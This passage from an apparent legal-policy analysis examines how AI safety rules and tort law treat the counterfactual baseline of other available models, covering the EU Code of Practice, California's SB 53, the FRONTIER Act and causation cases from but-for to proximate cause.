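4. It looks for risk scenarios that would be materially different for the new model, and must find none that it can reasonably foresee.
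5. It runs light-weight benchmarks. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any of them, beyond a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
6. It checks for other known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The company compares its model with the reference model separately for each risk, so a model may pass for cyberattacks and fail for biological weapons. If the company is less certain about the reference model or its measurements, it must allow a wider safety margin.

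If a model passes, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the regular six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It must still run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and put safety measures in place.

Under this comparison, if an attacker has the same 5% chance of success with the new model as with the reference model, the company carries over its earlier finding that a 5% chance is acceptable. A marginal risk assessment would instead subtract the reference model's risk and put the new model's contribution at zero, even if 5% were far too high. Williams and colleagues describe a similar principle in European transport regulation, called GAMAB after the French for "globally at least as good", which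 requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The Code's rule is looser for models from before July 2025, which can serve as references without having passed its assessment.

This baseline changes when the company chooses another reference model, or when the old one loses its status, for example because new evidence casts doubt on its safety. The company then has six months to find a replacement or do the work it had skipped. A rival's release does not change the baseline, and a rival's closed model would rarely qualify as a reference because the company would need to know so much about it.

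Small increases could still add up if a company used each new model as the reference for the next and disregarded a minor gain every time. The Code partly addresses this by requiring newer reference models to have "completed the full" assessment, but it is unclear whether a model that skipped the outside evaluation would meet that requirement.

### The exemption from security measures

The Code's other comparison is in its security commitment, which requires companies to protect a model's parameters from theft with measures such as encryption and background checks on staff. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The Code does not give a reason for the exemption, but stealing a model has little benefit when a more capable one is available to download.

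To use the exemption, a company has to find a suitable open-weight model and show that its own is less capable. If a closed model A and an open-weight model B are equally useful to an attacker, A's developer must still guard A, even though stealing it would add nothing to the attacker's chance of success. The developer can stop guarding A if B is better.

The text does not specify which capabilities to compare, and A might be worse than B at most tasks but better at biology. Companies that sign the Code agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That favours comparing the dangerous capabilities and refusing the exemption if A is better than B at any of them.

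This baseline moves whenever someone releases a more capable open-weight model, which, unlike a reference model, doesn't have to be safe. If a developer recklessly published a dangerous model, every company with a weaker model would no longer have a duty to guard it.

### Whether the Code allows comparison with competitors for safety measures

Safety measures, such as training a model to refuse requests or filtering its answers, are meant to stop people who have access to the model from misusing it. Williams and colleagues say the Code appears to allow comparison with open models for security, but they find it less clear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors for safety.

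A company could argue that the Code lets it set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and even suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market. It might then call a risk acceptable if a competitor's model already poses the same risk.

The arguments on the other side are better. The drafters wrote an exemption into the security commitment but not into the one on safety measures. For the four risks that every company must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), it must also define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and A's capabilities stay the same when B comes out. It must then justify how its tiers ensure that its own model's risk is acceptable. Information about competitors can inform that judgement but probably can't replace it.

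The Code's reporting rule has no public-information exclusion either. A company must report a death to the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved, if it knows or reasonably suspects that the involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the death. If an attacker killed sixty people using instructions that were both in a model's answers and on a public website, their public availability might exclude the case from California's reporting rule for harm from a catastrophic risk, but would not by itself exclude it from the European rule.

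### From the NTIA's test to the bills in Congress

In 2024, US federal policy was closer to a pure comparison. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, made marginal risk the test for restricting open-weight models. It recommended monitoring the evidence and not imposing restrictions at the time. Because the NTIA included closed models in the baseline, a capable new closed model could raise the baseline and reduce the marginal risk of an equally capable open one.

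Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) takes most of its definition from SB 53, including the phrase "materially contribute", the thresholds and the public-information exclusion.

The main difference is in the weapons clause. SB 53 covers "expert-level" help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons and covers any "assistance that is not publicly available". It could therefore apply to a model that helps a human hacker build a cyber weapon, a case SB 53 excludes because a human is in charge.

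The new phrase also weakens the rule against pointing to other models. Help that anyone can get from model B is "publicly available" in the ordinary sense, and the weapons clause doesn't say that foundation models don't count as sources. On that reading, B's release would excuse model A. Against this, the words "other than a foundation model" in the exclusion would then have almost no effect, since information matters most in the weapons cases. Reading the weapons clause to rule out foundation models as sources fits the bill as a whole better, but the sponsors could have made this clear by repeating those words there.

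Taken literally, the phrase would even excuse A because of A's own release, since A's help is publicly available once the public can use A. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), uses the wording "not otherwise publicly available". This avoids the problem but leaves unclear whether B counts.

Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations with a federal licence would also assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. The bill excludes some risks that would exist without the model, but has no matching exclusion for benefits. An assessor would therefore count the benefit of medical advice that a model repeats from a public website, but not the risk from weapons instructions that it repeats from one. A fair comparison would require the same baseline for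 both.

Two other federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### The definition Anthropic proposed

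In June 2026, Anthropic proposed laws that would apply to large developers, including itself. The proposal defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or the model's use or deployment, will "materially contribute to significant death, injury, or damage" (Anthropic, 2026). The definition has no numerical thresholds and no exclusion for publicly available information. A footnote recommends a definition "in line with" SB 53's, so legislators who followed the footnote closely would probably adopt California's exclusions too. If they copied only the main sentence, they would have to decide whether repeating publicly available information can be a material contribution.

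Other parts of the proposal measure risk without subtracting what competitors' models make possible. Developers would report the risk that remains after their own safeguards. Under one enforcement option, an agency could act if an assessment found that a developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with those safeguards. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, so it would be hard to excuse one model because a different developer's model is equally capable without excusing the other model for the same reason.

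Anthropic uses a comparison to decide when a developer must publish a new system card, a document on a model's abilities and test results. The baseline is the developer's earlier models. A card is due when a new model is materially more capable in one of the risk areas, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability.

### The clauses side by side

The table shows each instrument's causal wording, the other sources a developer can cite to reduce its responsibility or duties, and whether later AI releases change the baseline.

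| Instrument | Causal wording | Sources a developer can cite | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "caused or materially enabled" | Public sources, including AI models that the bill did not cover | Moving |
| SB 53 | "materially contribute" | Public sources other than foundation models | Nearly fixed |
| RAISE Act, first version | "caused or materially enabled" | None named | None stated |
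| RAISE Act, amended | "materially contribute" | Public sources other than foundation models | Nearly fixed |
| EU Code, outside testing and reporting | Risks "stemming from" the model | A safe reference model | Fixed until the reference changes |
| EU Code, security | Risks "stemming from" the model | Any more capable open-weight model | Moving |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | "materially contribute" | Public sources other than foundation models; for help with weapons, possibly other models too | Nearly fixed, or moving if other models count |
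| Anthropic's proposal | "materially contribute" | None in the definition; SB 53's if legislators follow the footnote | None stated, or nearly fixed with SB 53's exclusion |

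## How tort law decides whether something caused a harm

Judges in tort cases argued over phrases like "materially contribute" and "substantial factor" for decades before legislators put them into AI bills. Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person make a wrongdoer pay. A court first decides whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the injury. It then decides whether the connection is close enough to justify liability, and at this step it considers an attacker's own responsibility. Factual causation is hard to decide when a harm had more than one possible source, and courts have handled this in several ways. SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", so a court could draw on any of them.

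### The but-for test

Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. If it would not have, the conduct was a *but-for cause*. A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, also calls such a cause a necessary condition.

*Doull v. Foster*, a 2021 opinion by the highest court of Massachusetts, concerns a nurse practitioner who negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs. The patient later died. A defence expert testified that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome, and the jury found that the negligence had not caused the death. The nurse practitioner was therefore not liable.

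A harm can have many but-for causes. If an attacker could not have succeeded without a model, a stolen key card and a careless chemical supplier, all three are but-for causes of the deaths. The test runs into trouble when the attacker had more help than he needed. He might draw on several models in at least four ways:

- He takes one essential step from model A and another from model B.
- He gets the same complete plan from A and from B, and works from both.
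- He gets a complete plan from A and never opens B, which would have given him the same plan.
- He collects partial help from A, B and a third model, C, when help from any two would have been enough.

If an attacker needed a step from each of two models, both are but-for causes of the attack. If both gave him the same complete plan, neither is a but-for cause, because without one model he would still have had the plan from the other. Under this test, neither developer would count as having caused the deaths, even if a hundred people died in an attack that followed both models' instructions.

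A harm is *overdetermined* when two or more sources would each have been enough to cause it. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire would have destroyed it alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railway's fire had merged with another fire, and the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to accept the other fire as a defense to liability.

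The but-for test also has its own baseline, in which the court removes the defendant's conduct and leaves everything else in place, including rival products. In risk assessment terms, this is a moving baseline, because the release of a rival product B can mean that the defendant's product A no longer counts as a cause under the test.

### The Restatement's exception for sufficient causes

The Restatements of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, don't bind courts, but courts often follow them. H2O's *Causation in Fact*, a chapter of an online casebook, reproduces the two main provisions of the third Restatement of Torts. Section 26 adopts the but-for test. Section 27 adds an exception for cases where each of several acts alone would have been a but-for cause "at the same time" without the others. Each act then counts as a factual cause. This exception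 covers an attacker who worked from two complete plans, so A and B would both be causes.

Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as siding firmly with *Anderson*, so that a wrongdoer's conduct can be a factual cause even if another, simultaneous sufficient cause was innocent. On that reading, A's developer could not avoid being found a factual cause by showing that B's developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The innocence of the other cause may still affect the amount of damages. Sebok explains in *Damages* that the Institute's newer volume on remedies makes two wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages, and deals separately with a wrongdoer whose conduct coincided with an innocent cause.

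Section 27's wording doesn't obviously cover the attacker who needed help from any two of three models, since no model was enough alone. The Institute's commentary extends the section to this case. In its example, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over. The force of any two of them would have been enough to move the car, but no one person's would have been. Each person belongs to a "causal set" of two that would have been sufficient, so all three are causes. A federal appeals court took up the idea in *June v. Union Carbide* (2009). According to the Tort Report's *Court uses new Restatement to clarify* (2009), the court required conduct to be either a but-for cause or a necessary part of a causal set that would probably have caused the injury without the other causes.

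Weigand, a practising lawyer, objects that under the causal-set approach a person can count as a cause even if their conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. This is true of each of the three people who leaned on the car. But if the law cleared all three for that reason, the owner would have no claim against anyone, even though only their leaning moved the car.

Causal sets could also include very small contributions, so section 36 excludes liability for a "trivial contribution" to a causal set when the harm had multiple sufficient causes. If A gave the attacker a full plan and B only corrected his spelling, B's developer could rely on section 36. The section does not protect a developer whose model made a small contribution that was a but-for cause, such as supplying one missing temperature setting without which the attack would have failed.

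### When the second model stood ready but was never used

When developers point to competitors, they probably have most in mind the attacker who gets his plan from A and never opens B. This case differs from the merged fires because B contributed nothing to the attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* compares the merged fires to a fire that burns a house down shortly before a second one would have. Neither fire is a but-for cause of the loss, since the other would have destroyed the house. Courts still hold the person who started the first fire liable, but not the person who started the second.

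One way to reach that result is to define the harm by when it happened. Without the first fire, the house would have stood a little longer, so that fire was necessary for the house to burn when it did. This argument works against A's developer if switching to B would have delayed the attacker by a week, but not if B would have answered just as fast. Another way is to define the harm by its exact details. B might have suggested a different method, which would make A necessary for this particular attack. But if the harm is defined in enough detail, almost anything becomes a cause, such as the brand of gloves the attacker wore.

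The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, avoids describing the harm so narrowly. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition c is a cause of a harm e if there is a set S of conditions that were actually present such that:

1. S includes c.
2. S is sufficient for e.
3. S without c is not sufficient for e.

This test differs from the but-for test because the set as a whole need not be necessary for e. For the attacker who used only A, the set contains his intention, materials and skills, and A's plan. Together these were enough for the attack, but they would not have been enough without the plan, so A is a cause. No such set contains a plan from B, because B never gave him one. B was ready to help, but a set that relies on this readiness must also include the attacker asking B, which he didn't do.

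For merged plans, the analyst builds one set with A's plan and another with B's, and both models count as causes. With three partial helpers, the set can contain any two, so all three are causes. The test's weakness is that the analyst has to know which combinations of help would have been sufficient, which requires the same kind of guess about what would have happened as the but-for test.

### California's "substantial factor"

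SB 53 is a California statute, and California's courts use the phrase "substantial factor" instead. Baxter (1997) explained for the state's Supreme Court, in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.*, that conduct is a factual cause of an injury if it was a substantial factor in producing it. Charles Rutherford died of lung cancer after working for about forty years at a naval shipyard, where he breathed dust from many asbestos products. One of them was Kaylo, an insulation that Owens-Illinois made from 1948 to 1958. Rutherford had also smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for at least thirty years.

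Nobody could tell which company's fibres had started the cancer. Scientists did not know whether each exposure adds to the growth of a tumour or one fibre, or one group of fibres, starts it alone. Baxter concluded that the family only had to show that exposure to Kaylo was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in the total dose of asbestos and hence in the risk of cancer. The threshold was low, because a contribution only had to be "more than negligible or theoretical". The jury had put Owens-Illinois's share of the fault at 1.2%.

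Baxter also warned against letting defendants use the word "substantial" to escape liability for harm that would not have happened without them. The substantial-factor test was meant to help claimants by extending the but-for test, not to add a second requirement. If A was a but-for cause of an attack, its developer could not argue in a California tort case that contributing one paragraph of a long plan was too little to matter.

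*Viner v. Sweet*, a 2003 California Supreme Court decision, kept that extension narrow. A couple had sold their shares in an audiobook company and blamed their lawyer for bad terms. A jury awarded them more than $13 million, although they had not tried to prove that the buyer would have agreed to anything better. The Supreme Court held that they had to prove it. A claimant must show either that the harm would not have occurred but for the negligence or that the negligence was a "concurrent independent cause", which the court defined as one of several forces operating independently at the same time, each sufficient alone to cause the harm. Justia's *CACI No. 430. Causation*, a standard instruction for California juries, contains the same exception to the but-for test.

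*Viner* covers an attacker who worked from two complete plans, but it doesn't clearly cover the other cases. The definition requires a cause to be sufficient alone, and no model was if the attacker needed any two of three. If B was available but unused, it was not "operating" at all. A's developer could then argue that the but-for test applies and that A fails it. Under the first-fire cases, a cause that never took effect is no defence for one that did. That rule is well established for fires, but B's availability is a weaker fact than an approaching fire, because it matters only if the attacker would have switched to B, and that prediction might be wrong.

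Other states have moved away from California's phrase. The Massachusetts court in *Doull* found "substantial factor" both too strict and too lenient, because jurors might think a but-for cause also had to be large, or they might skip causation and punish negligence that seemed serious. Judges there now explain the twin fires to a jury when a case calls for it and use the but-for test otherwise. Creedon and Gazda (2021), in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, note that the court left toxic-exposure cases out of the change. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) attributes some of the confusion to courts' use of "substantial factor" for two separate problems: harms with several sufficient causes and toxic exposures whose effects nobody can trace.

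This is how the main tests apply to the four attackers:

| How he used the models | But-for test alone | Third Restatement | *Viner v. Sweet* | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One essential step each from A and B | A and B are causes | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| The same complete plan from A and B | Neither | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| A complete plan from A, with B unused | Neither | Probably A, though section 27 doesn't cover it | Disputed, but probably A | A |
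| Partial help from A, B and C, any two enough | None | All three, apart from trivial help | Unclear | All three |

### Material contribution in Britain and Canada

British courts have used the phrase "material contribution" since *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). Wardlaw worked in a steel foundry and developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from hammers, for which there was no effective dust extraction at the time. A smaller part came from grinding machines whose extraction pipes the employer had failed to keep clear. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because the dust from the grinders had materially contributed to the disease. Lord Reid said that any contribution is material unless it is too small to count in law.

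Lawyers still disagree about whether *Bonnington* departs from the but-for test. The disease gets worse as more dust collects in the lungs, so the grinders probably made Wardlaw sicker than the hammers alone would have. If so, their dust was a but-for cause of part of his illness. The same question could arise under SB 53, which sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If an attacker kills 60 people with A's help and would have killed 40 without it, A is a but-for cause of only 20 deaths. Whether A "materially contributed" to a disaster above the threshold depends on whether one counts only those 20 deaths or all 60.

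In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), the House of Lords extended liability from contributing to a harm to contributing to the risk of harm. McGhee cleaned out brick kilns and, because his employer provided no showers, cycled home covered in dust. He developed a skin disease. Doctors agreed that washing at work would have lowered his risk, but could not say that it would have prevented the disease. The Lords still held the employer liable. *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) applied similar reasoning to workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had negligently exposed each worker, and scientists could not identify whose asbestos had caused the disease. The Lords held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk.

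*Fairchild* fits a case where an attacker used either A or B but destroyed the records, so nobody can tell which. It fits poorly when the records show that he used A, because the evidence about what happened is then complete and the dispute is over whether B's availability should excuse A.

Canada's Supreme Court limited the contribution-to-risk rule in *Clements v Clements* (2012). A man was speeding on an overloaded motorcycle when a nail fell out of the rear tyre and the tyre deflated. His wife, who was riding behind him, suffered a serious brain injury in the crash. She could not prove that a slower, lighter motorcycle would have stayed upright. The court ordered a new trial under the but-for test and reserved the contribution-to-risk rule for cases that meet two conditions. The injury would not have happened without the negligence of two or more wrongdoers taken together, and the claimant,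 through no fault of her own, cannot show which of them caused it because each can blame the other. The wife's case did not qualify because her husband was the only possible wrongdoer. The case of the attacker whose records were destroyed might qualify if both developers were negligent and the attacker needed at least one of their models to succeed.

*Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), an insurance case, goes further beyond the but-for test than any other British case. Businesses had policies that covered losses from an outbreak of disease within a set distance, often 25 miles. When the government closed businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, insurers argued that it would have done so even without the local cases of the disease, because there were so many elsewhere. Insurers could have made the same argument about every area, so hardly any policy would have paid out. The UK Supreme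 Court held that each case of the disease was an equally effective cause of the national restrictions, so a single local case could be enough for a policy to apply. The judges compared the cases to twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough.

The judgment supports counting A when several models each added something to an attack. But the judges were deciding what the parties to an insurance contract had agreed to, and they did not lay down a general rule of causation. A shopkeeper who buys cover against local disease expects it to apply in a pandemic, whereas nobody has made a comparable agreement about what counts against a model.

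### How far the asbestos analogy goes

Williams and colleagues use a hypothetical example to apply this part of the law to AI developers. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mining company could say that its failure to protect him made no difference, because the other four would have made him ill. Some courts would still hold every company liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers who relax their safeguards because a competitor has weak ones could be held liable in the same way.

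The courts would not all agree. The Restatement's causal sets would include every mine, and *Rutherford* would include any mine that added substantially to the worker's risk. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co and Honeywell International Co v Boomer* (2013), Virginia's Supreme Court rejected the "substantial contributing factor" standard and required an exposure "sufficient" to have caused the disease. Taken literally, that requirement would clear all five mines, since no exposure in the example was enough alone.

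The asbestos example best fits attacks in which several models each supplied part of the help. Doses from different mines add up in a worker's lungs, but a second copy of the same plan gives an attacker nothing new. The attacker who used only A is more like a worker who spent his whole career at one mine but could have worked at an equally dusty one. The company that ran his mine would be very unlikely to escape liability by arguing that he could have inhaled as much dust elsewhere.

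According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American courts usually impose no liability for overdetermined omissions, although they do for overdetermined acts. A developer might therefore try to describe its conduct as a failure to add safeguards, while claimants would describe it as the release of an unsafe model. The claimants' description seems more natural, because a developer that offers a model to the public has also acted, just as a mining company acts when it sends a worker into the dust.

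### "Results from" in *Burrage* and many contributors in *Paroline*

Two 2014 US Supreme Court decisions show how much the test for causation depends on a statute's wording and purpose. In *Burrage v. United States*, a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin supplied by Burrage. Federal law imposed a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant supplied. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death but could not say that the man would have lived without it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the court, held that "results from" normally requires but-for causation and that the evidence did not support the twenty-year minimum.

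Scalia pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. He also thought a contributing-cause test was too vague for a criminal statute, because judges would have to decide how large a contribution must be. The court left open what would happen if the heroin had been enough to kill the man by itself. *Burrage* therefore doesn't settle the case of two complete plans, even under a statute that says "results from".

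Three months later, the court decided *Paroline v. United States*, which concerned a man who possessed images of a child's sexual abuse. The victim sought nearly $3.4 million from him for losses from the worldwide circulation of the images. Thousands of other people had them, and her losses would have been about the same without him. Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged that conduct that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome has not caused it in a strict sense. But he wrote that "alternative and less demanding causal standards are necessary in certain circumstances", a passage that the *Doull* opinion on FindLaw quotes. The court held that Paroline should pay part of her losses, in an amount that reflected his relative role in causing them.

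The two decisions differ less than their results suggest. Burrage faced a much longer prison sentence under a law whose wording ordinarily requires but-for causation. Paroline faced a payment under a law meant to compensate victims, and a but-for test would have left the victim with nothing from any of the thousands of offenders. Criminal cases don't always use the but-for test. Jenkins (2023), in *People v. Carney*, recalled that California's Supreme Court had upheld a murder conviction after a gunfight killed a bystander, although nobody knew which of two gunmen had fired the fatal shot. The court had treated the defendant's part in the gunfight as a "substantial concurrent" cause.

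### Three readings of "materially contribute" in SB 53

Under the strictest reading, A materially contributes to a disaster only if the disaster would not have happened without A. California's courts normally require this in negligence cases, as *Viner* shows, and a developer could argue that legislators have that rule in mind when they use causal words. The reading fits the Legislature's stated interest in marginal risk. It also gives developers a familiar test in a statute that carries penalties, whereas nobody knows in advance how much contribution is "material".

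On a broader reading, A contributes if its help was a more than trivial part of what was enough for the attack, even if B could have replaced it. This is roughly the NESS test with a minimum size added, and it is close to what Lord Reid meant by "material" in *Bonnington*. *Burrage* supports this reading because Scalia used "contributes to" as his example of wording that would not require a but-for cause. *Rutherford* also supports it because it sets a low threshold for a contribution. Neither decision binds a California court on the meaning of SB 53, but they show that lawyers commonly understand "contribute" to mean less than "cause" in the strict sense.

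The broadest reading would follow *McGhee* and count A if it materially increased the risk, even when nobody can show that its help played a part in the deaths. This is hard to accept because SB 53 already refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death, injury or damage. If "contribute" also meant adding to a risk, the Act would cover the risk that a model will increase a risk. Moreover, *Fairchild* and *Clements* relaxed the test for claimants who could not prove which wrongdoer had harmed them, and a developer assessing its own model before release is not in that position.

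The broader of the two remaining readings is more convincing. The but-for test removes A and leaves B in place, so it would count foundation models as alternative sources even though the public-information exclusion rules them out. The test also serves a different purpose. In *Viner*, the court wanted to stop clients from making their lawyers pay for losses the lawyers had not caused, whereas SB 53's definition mostly determines what a developer must assess and disclose. A developer that discloses a risk B also poses does some extra work but doesn't pay for anyone else's wrongdoing.

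A's developer could still reasonably argue that A might not raise the probability of the harm, because B is available. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of patterns in the case law, conduct that doesn't raise the probability of a harm usually doesn't count as its cause. But when a fire burns down a house that another fire was about to reach, courts count the first fire as a cause, even though it also added nothing to the probability that the house would burn down.

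### From one past event to a future probability

A court looks back at one event. After an attack, investigators may have the attacker's conversations with A, his notes and his failed experiments, and may be able to tell whether he ever opened B. An assessor working before A's release has none of this evidence and has to estimate how often attackers of various kinds would use A and succeed.

Even a court must compare what happened with what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The California Supreme Court observed in *Viner* that causation "always requires evaluation of hypothetical situations". But a court must reach a verdict about one attacker, while someone assessing an AI model must estimate a probability across many possible attackers.

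Courts already have a method for turning such probabilities into verdicts. Studies of toxic substances can show that a group of exposed people gets a disease more often, but not which members of the group would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), another draft, reports that courts generally let a jury find causation if exposure more than doubles the rate of disease. If R is the rate with exposure divided by the rate without it, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened otherwise is:

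(R − 1) / R

When R is 2, the share is one half, so when R is above 2, the exposure more likely than not caused a given person's disease. The same formula applies to the attacker whose chance of success with A is 5%, as long as A never spoils an attack that would have succeeded without it.

| What he has without A | Chance without A | Chance with A | Share of successful attacks that would have failed without A |
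|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 2% | 5% | 60% |
| Older public models as well | 3% | 5% | 40% |
| Model B as well | 5% | 5% | 0% |

If an attack succeeded and the only alternatives to A were search engines and textbooks, a court could find that A was probably a but-for cause. If older models were available, the court could not find this without better evidence about this attacker. Neither the share nor the ratio it is calculated from measures how many people would die, so the share isn't enough to decide whether A should have been released.

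The assessor also needs a different probability under each reading of SB 53. On the but-for reading, the chance that A materially contributes to a success by this attacker is 3%, 2% or zero, depending on the row. On the broader reading, it can be as high as 5% in every row, because a successful attack counts whenever A's help played a real part in it. It may be lower, since an attacker who has A might ignore its advice or succeed with a plan from B. The assessor would have to estimate the probability of each way the attacker might use the models and succeed, then add up the probabilities of those in which A's help played a real part.

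Tort scholars disagree about whether the law should look for past causes at all. According to Robertson (2009), some see tort law as a way to put right a wrong between two people, which requires that the defendant actually caused the injury. Economic analysts see it as a way to promote the efficient use of resources, and one whom Robertson quotes thinks they can largely do without causation. It may be enough for them that conduct raises the probability of harm, which is also what uplift measures.

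## When a criminal user or public information stands between the model and the harm

Even if a court finds that model A was a factual cause of an attack, A's developer may not be liable, because the attacker chose to commit the crime. The court must still decide whether the connection between A and the attack is close enough for liability. Many courts call this question *proximate cause*, and the third Restatement of Torts calls it *scope of liability*.

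### Crimes that a careful supplier would expect

Courts once tended to excuse a careless defendant if someone else then committed a deliberate crime. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed tank car into a street in Louisville, and a man's match ignited it. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he struck the match carelessly, but not if he did so maliciously, because the railway did not have to anticipate arson.

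Under the modern rule, stated in section 449 of the second Restatement, a third person's crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A landlord who lets security lapse in a building with a history of robberies is careless because someone may rob a tenant. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held such a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder had attacked in a hallway. By the same reasoning, if releasing A was careless because it would help someone make a pathogen, A's developer can't escape liability on the ground that a criminal made it.

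It is less clear whether the developer must have foreseen one person's plan or only the kind of crime, and the result may depend on which a court requires. Developers write scenarios because they expect that some users may attempt such crimes, so they would find it hard to argue afterwards that nobody could have expected any. But they usually can't tell which user will make the attempt, or when.

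The availability of other models can matter earlier, when a court decides whether the defendant was careless. Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that a defendant should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose ten attackers a year each have a 5% chance of success with model A, and each success kills 1,000 people. If withholding A would leave them with older public models and a 3% chance, it would save 200 lives a year on average. If they could instead use model B, which is equally helpful, withholding A would save nobody, and Hand's formula would hardly justify even a small burden.

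Hand had also held, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that tugboat owners could be negligent for going to sea without working radios even though most of the industry did the same. A developer therefore can't prove it was careful just by showing that its rivals have equally weak safeguards. The tugboat case doesn't fully answer the argument about B, though, because a radio was just as useful on one tug whether or not other tugs had one, whereas safeguards on A are less useful if an attacker can switch to B.

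### A murder manual, social media and guns

Claimants sometimes go further and argue that a supplier aided and abetted the crime. This usually requires more than carelessness.

In 1993 James Perry killed three people, including an eight-year-old boy and his mother. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the boy's father, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry to get $2 million that the boy had won in a legal settlement. Perry had prepared with *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin. The trial judge dismissed the case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that the judge found the book repugnant but did not consider it incitement, because it contained no command to kill immediately and Perry had bought it a year before the murders.

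The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had made the unusual concession that it intended the book as a training manual for murderers, and relied entirely on the First Amendment. Judge Michael Luttig, writing for the court, held that a jury could find that Paladin had aided the murders. He wrote that the instructions were so detailed that it was as if the instructor had been present at the planning and the killing. But he accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. He also distinguished films and broadcasts that criminals copy, because their makers don't intend to help anyone commit a crime. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether the book had contributed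 to the deaths.

The Supreme Court considered suppliers with no such purpose in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms to recruit and raise money. A federal statute imposes liability on anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance," an act of international terrorism. The court read this to require "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. It also reasoned that weaker evidence of knowledge calls for stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. The family had not alleged that ISIS planned the attack on the platforms or got special treatment from the companies, and the court dismissed the claim.

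Two years later, Justice Elena Kagan applied similar principles to guns in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico's government had sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. Kagan wrote that an accomplice must intend to bring about a crime and take an affirmative step to further it. A merchant who sells goods on the open market is not an accomplice just because he knows some buyers will misuse them, even if he could do more to prevent it. The court did not decide whether the manufacturers were a proximate cause of the violence.

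Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It also gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although federal officials had warned it that doctors were using it as an illegal source. These facts were enough to make the pharmacy a participant in the doctor's crimes.

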